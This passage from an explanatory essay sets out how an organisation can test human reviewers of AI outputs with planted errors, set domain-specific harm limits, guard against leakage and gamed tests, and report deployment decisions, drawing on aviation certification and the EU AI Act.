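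| Legal summaries | 33% | 6 of 40 | at most 27% | Pass |
| Drug dosing | 10% | 30 of 100 | at least 22% | Fail |
| Laboratory protocols | 40% | 16 of 20 | at least 60% | Fail |

If the legal summaries had contained half as many planted errors and reviewers had missed 3 of the 20, the measured miss rate would still be 15%, but its upper bound would be 34%, just over the limit. The organisation would not be able to tell whether the reviewers were good enough.

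Testing several domains also creates several chances of a wrong pass. The correction is the same as for picking out the worst domain, and with five limits it means using 99% bounds. It would then take 44 planted errors with no misses, instead of 29, to support a 10% limit. All five verdicts in the table stay the same with these bounds.

The passes also depend on the harm figures. Legal summaries would fail if a missed error did more than about 24 units of harm, only a fifth above the assumed 20. A much larger test that confirmed the 15% miss rate would raise that threshold to nearly 44 units. When nobody can estimate harm precisely, testing the reviewers more thoroughly is a practical way to gain some margin.

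### Supported, defeated and unresolved

Reynolds describes a similar test at the hypothetical law firm that tolerates substantive defects in 3% of reviewed memos. The firm freezes the system, including the model, the legal database and the review instructions. It then draws 200 past requests about termination clauses and 200 about reasonable notice, with at most one from each client's file. Before the system writes anything, two lawyers independently list the authorities each memo must cite, so the system's search can't influence the standard.

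The system answers each request twice. The second time, the firm puts similar but legally irrelevant cases near the top of the search results, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Different lawyers review the two answers, and scorers count the defects in each before and after review.

A claim is *supported* if the upper bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no untraceable citation remains. It is *defeated* if the lower bound is above 3% or an untraceable citation remains. Any other claim is *unresolved*.

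| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | One-sided 95% bound | Untraceable citations left | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Termination, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
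| Notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

Most of the difference between the two kinds of request comes from review. The system's drafts on notice are about a third more likely to be defective than its drafts on termination. But reviewers missed 35% of the defective drafts on notice and 3% of those on termination, assuming they introduced no defects of their own. Better drafts would help, but the firm would gain more from finding out why its lawyers miss so many defective drafts on notice.

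The unresolved claim shows how hard it is to meet a 3% limit with 200 cases. A process passes only if it has at most one defect, so a process that leaves defects in 1% of memos would pass just 40% of the time. With 400 cases, it would pass about 89% of the time. Reynolds allows the firm to collect more cases with irrelevant search results, but not to improve the measured defect rate by mixing in cases with ordinary search results.

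Even the supported claim covers only termination requests that meet the firm's written criteria, with the same system and the same review. Performance with a later model or database is unresolved because the firm has not observed it. Finding no untraceable citations in 200 memos doesn't rule them out, since that result is consistent with a rate of up to about 1.5%.

### Strengthening review in the domains that fail

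A domain that fails a limit cannot be released with its present review, but the organisation may be able to improve the review. Adding a second pharmacist with the same 30% miss rate would bring dosing within the 10% limit only if the correlation between the two pharmacists' misses were below 0.05, which is unlikely for two people with the same training who read the same screen.

A program that recalculates every dose is more promising because it can fail for different reasons than pharmacists do. If it caught five in six of the serious errors that pharmacists now miss, the miss rate would fall to 5% and expected harm to 20 units. To support this claim, the organisation could plant 200 dosing errors and allow up to 12 misses. A process with a 5% miss rate would pass this test about 80% of the time.

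The money could come from domains with room to spare. Lonkar shows that review is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it costs. In the notation of the invented profile, reviewing one output is worthwhile if its cost $c$, measured in harm units, satisfies

$$c < e_k(1 - m_k)h_k.$$

The right-hand side is 0.70 for a dosing order and 0.0095 for a letter, so a dosing review prevents about 74 times as much harm. The organisation could stop reviewing 79% of its letters and still meet the limit for letters. This would add 37.5 units of harm in letters but free nearly ten letter reviews for every dosing order. If the savings were enough for the program, expected harm from dosing would fall by 100 units.

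The table compares the options by expected harm, leaving the letter reviews as they are.

| Option | Requests the model handles | Expected harm from the model | Limits |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Release everywhere | 10,000 | 235.5 | Dosing and protocols fail |
| Withhold dosing and protocols | 9,500 | 35.5 | All released domains pass |
| Withhold protocols, add the program for dosing | 9,900 | 55.5 | All pass, if a new test supports the 5% rate |
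| Delay | 0 | 0 | None apply |

A fair comparison includes the harm from people doing the work instead, the value of the time saved, and the cost of the review. Counting only harm from the model would favor delay, because an unused model does no harm. But somebody still has to write the letters and calculate the doses, and people make serious errors too. If staff writing the 400 dosing orders themselves would leave more than one uncaught serious error in 10,000 orders, the third option does less harm than the second.

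### Precedents in aviation and European law

European and American certification guidance for large aeroplanes classifies failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and requires lower probabilities for worse effects. A *major* failure condition should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a *hazardous* one no more than once in ten million, and a *catastrophic* one no more than once in a billion. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. A manufacturer can't make up for an unreliable flight control by improving unrelated parts of the aircraft.

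The limit for catastrophic conditions also shows how to derive limits from an overall target. According to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, regulators started from a target of one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million flight hours. They assumed an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that target. An organisation that divides its work into more domains should divide its total allowance in the same way.

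Oversight can't adopt aviation's numerical targets, because proving a miss rate of one in a billion with planted errors alone would take about three billion of them. Aviation engineers instead combine the failure probabilities of separate parts, which works only if they have accounted for causes that could make several parts fail together. An organisation can combine a low error rate with a moderate miss rate in a similar way, as long as the remaining errors aren't the ones reviewers are worst at finding.

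The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also treats risks separately. Emmerson and colleagues list its four main categories as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Under the version published in July 2025, developers who sign the code commit to setting criteria for accepting each systemic risk they identify, normally as measurable tiers based on what the model can do. They must apply these criteria with a safety margin and judge both each risk and the overall risk. If the risks aren't acceptable, they must take measures such as restricting or withholding the model. The code sets out this process, but developers largely decide how strict it is because they choose the criteria.

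The code is voluntary. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the European Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply. Unlike an official harmonised standard, the code doesn't give developers who follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

For AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, the duty of human oversight also varies with the stakes. The current official text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article does not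 set a maximum miss rate.

This duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. An organisation that wants a numerical threshold for acceptable oversight still has to set its own.

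### When withheld work leaks back

A general-purpose model can calculate a dose in the same window in which it writes a letter, so withholding a domain may not keep the work out. A nurse might ask for a letter that explains a new prescription and let the model fill in the dose. If a tenth of the withheld requests slipped through unreviewed, they would do

$$0.1 \times (400 + 100) = 50 \text{ units}$$

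of harm. The total would be 85.5 units instead of 35.5, still well below the 235.5 from releasing the model everywhere.

An unreviewed request does as much harm as one whose reviewer misses every error. Withholding the model from a domain therefore reduces harm there only if the share of requests that leak is smaller than the present miss rate, which is 30% for dosing and 80% for protocols. To keep each domain within its allowance of 40 units, the organisation has to limit leakage to 10% for dosing and 40% for protocols, the same percentages as the highest acceptable miss rates.

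Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often work leaks between domains in this way, but an organisation can look for leakage in its own records. If a tenth of the withheld requests leaked, about one output in 190 would contain dosing or protocol work, and a random sample of about 570 outputs would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Blocking these requests in the ordering software and telling people who review letters to pass any dose to a pharmacist would be better still. If the organisation can't keep leakage within the limit, it should review the domain properly or delay the release.

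### When a limit rejects the safer option

Withholding the model can cause harm even if nothing leaks. Suppose hospital staff who write dosing orders without the model leave an uncaught serious error in one order in 1,000. Over 400 orders, that error rate would cause 200 units of harm, compared with 120 for the model with its current reviewers. The limit of 40 units would block the model and leave patients with the more dangerous process.

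This objection is sound, but it applies to limits that cover only the model. An organisation can avoid the problem by testing its existing process against the same limit. If both fail, the limit gives no reason to prefer the existing process, and the organisation could use the model temporarily if it does less harm. The organisation should also set a date by which dosing must meet the limit, or "better than before" could become the permanent standard. In the example, adding the program would reduce the harm to 20 units, so accepting 120 would be hard to justify for long.

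The comparison requires evidence about both processes. In the example, the model is safer if staff alone leave more than six uncaught errors in 10,000 orders. Few organisations know that figure precisely enough, and a team eager to deploy the model could easily assume a convenient one. The two processes may also harm different people. If the model reduced errors for adults but increased them for newborns, a lower total wouldn't be enough to justify the change.

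### One number, and how teams can game it

Leaders will often ask for a single figure anyway. Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had explored their dashboard of AI risk scores. Twenty said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The survey was small and self-reported, but it suggests that readers can feel comfortable with a score without knowing its limits.

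If no number were provided, someone else would probably calculate a worse one. The most useful figure for the deployment decision is the expected harm from the domains proposed for release, with the withheld domains named in the same sentence. A leader would read, "35.5 units per 10,000 outputs, with drug dosing and laboratory protocols withheld."

Any measure that affects a decision gives people a reason to manipulate it. Reynolds acknowledges that an evaluator can make a failing claim pass by narrowing it. The law firm, for example, could look at its results on notice requests and then redefine the permitted requests as the ones that went well. The firm can guard against this by naming any narrower fallback before the test, such as Reynolds's suggestion of offering only search suggestions for notice requests.

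A team can also repeat a test until it passes by chance. Reviewers whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit have up to a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but up to a 23% chance of passing at least once in five. An organisation should therefore record every attempt and use new planted errors each time, without telling reviewers which outputs contain them. Someone outside the team under test should choose the errors, because a team could meet almost any limit by choosing easy ones.

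### Who sets the limits, and when to test again

The people accountable for the harm should set the limits, with advice from specialists in each domain and from people the errors would affect. In a hospital, that could mean the medical director, pharmacists and patient representatives. The team that wants to deploy the model can explain the drawbacks of a strict limit but shouldn't choose the limit. Lonkar also insists that nobody relax a limit after seeing the test results.

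As Reynolds points out, a developer knows which version of the model it tested and what has changed since, but only the deploying organisation can observe its own requests, reviewers and consequences. A contract should therefore require the developer to announce changes. If the developer will neither announce changes nor let the organisation keep a fixed version, the organisation should permit fewer uses.

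The testers need to be independent of both the team and the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that British guidance for public-sector AI calls for testing by people outside the project team but doesn't specify how independent they have to be. In their calculations, an internal team that relies on a second AI agent from the same model family and on the provider's own logs finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumed failure rates, but any tester or review aid built on the same model is likely to share its blind spots.

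A test result stays valid only while the conditions behind it last. Lonkar treats a change to any part of the process, including the instructions given to a model, as a new version that needs approval. Retesting everything after each change would be impractical, and Reynolds proposes repeating only the parts that the change affects. For the invented organisation, that could mean:

| Change | What to repeat |
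|---|---|
| New model or new version | Serious-error rates and miss rates in every critical domain |
| New review staff, or much less time per review | Miss rates and false-alarm rates in the domains they review |
| New or changed review aid | Miss rates with the aid, in every domain where reviewers use it |
| More work, or a different mix of requests | The calculation of acceptable miss rates, and the error rates if requests have become harder |
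| A serious error that reached someone | An investigation, then a new test in that domain |
| A year without any of these | A smaller test with new planted errors |

Growth in volume is easy to overlook because it can happen without any change to the model or the reviewers. If the number of dosing orders doubled, a limit of 40 units would allow a miss rate of only 5% instead of 10%, so the improved dosing process would have no margin left.

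Some changes leave only indirect signs, such as longer requests or more corrections by reviewers. Lonkar treats these signs as a reason to sample and check outputs, because they can't show by themselves that the error rate has risen. The organisation should also be able to quickly return to the last approved version while it investigates.

### A one-page report

The person who decides needs enough information to question the recommendation, preferably on a single page. Reynolds recommends a record in which every entry is a value, a sampling rule or a named document, which leaves little room for assurances such as "robust human oversight". The report for the invented organisation could contain the following:

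| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Release for letters, software changes and legal summaries; withhold drug dosing and laboratory protocols |
| What the approval covers | The named model version, review instructions, reviewers and review aids, until the next scheduled test |
| Verdict for each domain | Acceptable miss rate, misses and planted errors in the test, confidence bound, pass or fail |
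| False alarms | The share of sound work that reviewers reject in each domain |
| Expected harm | 35.5 units per 10,000 outputs, or about 74 if every released domain is at its upper bound |
| Estimates that could change the decision | Harm from a missed legal error: assumed 20 units, fails to pass above about 24 |
| Known weak spots | Newborn orders, if dosing returns; uses that nobody has tested; tools that several domains share |
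| Leakage | Measured share of withheld requests that reach the model, against 10% for dosing and 40% for protocols |
| Cost of withholding | Staff time, delays and the errors people make when they do the work themselves |
| Who decided and who tested | Names, dates, and every test attempt, including failures |
| What reopens the decision | The changes that require a new test, and the person who can suspend use |

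The verdicts should come before the total expected harm, so that readers first see which domains failed. Most of the other entries fit on one line each, with the full profile and test records attached for checking.
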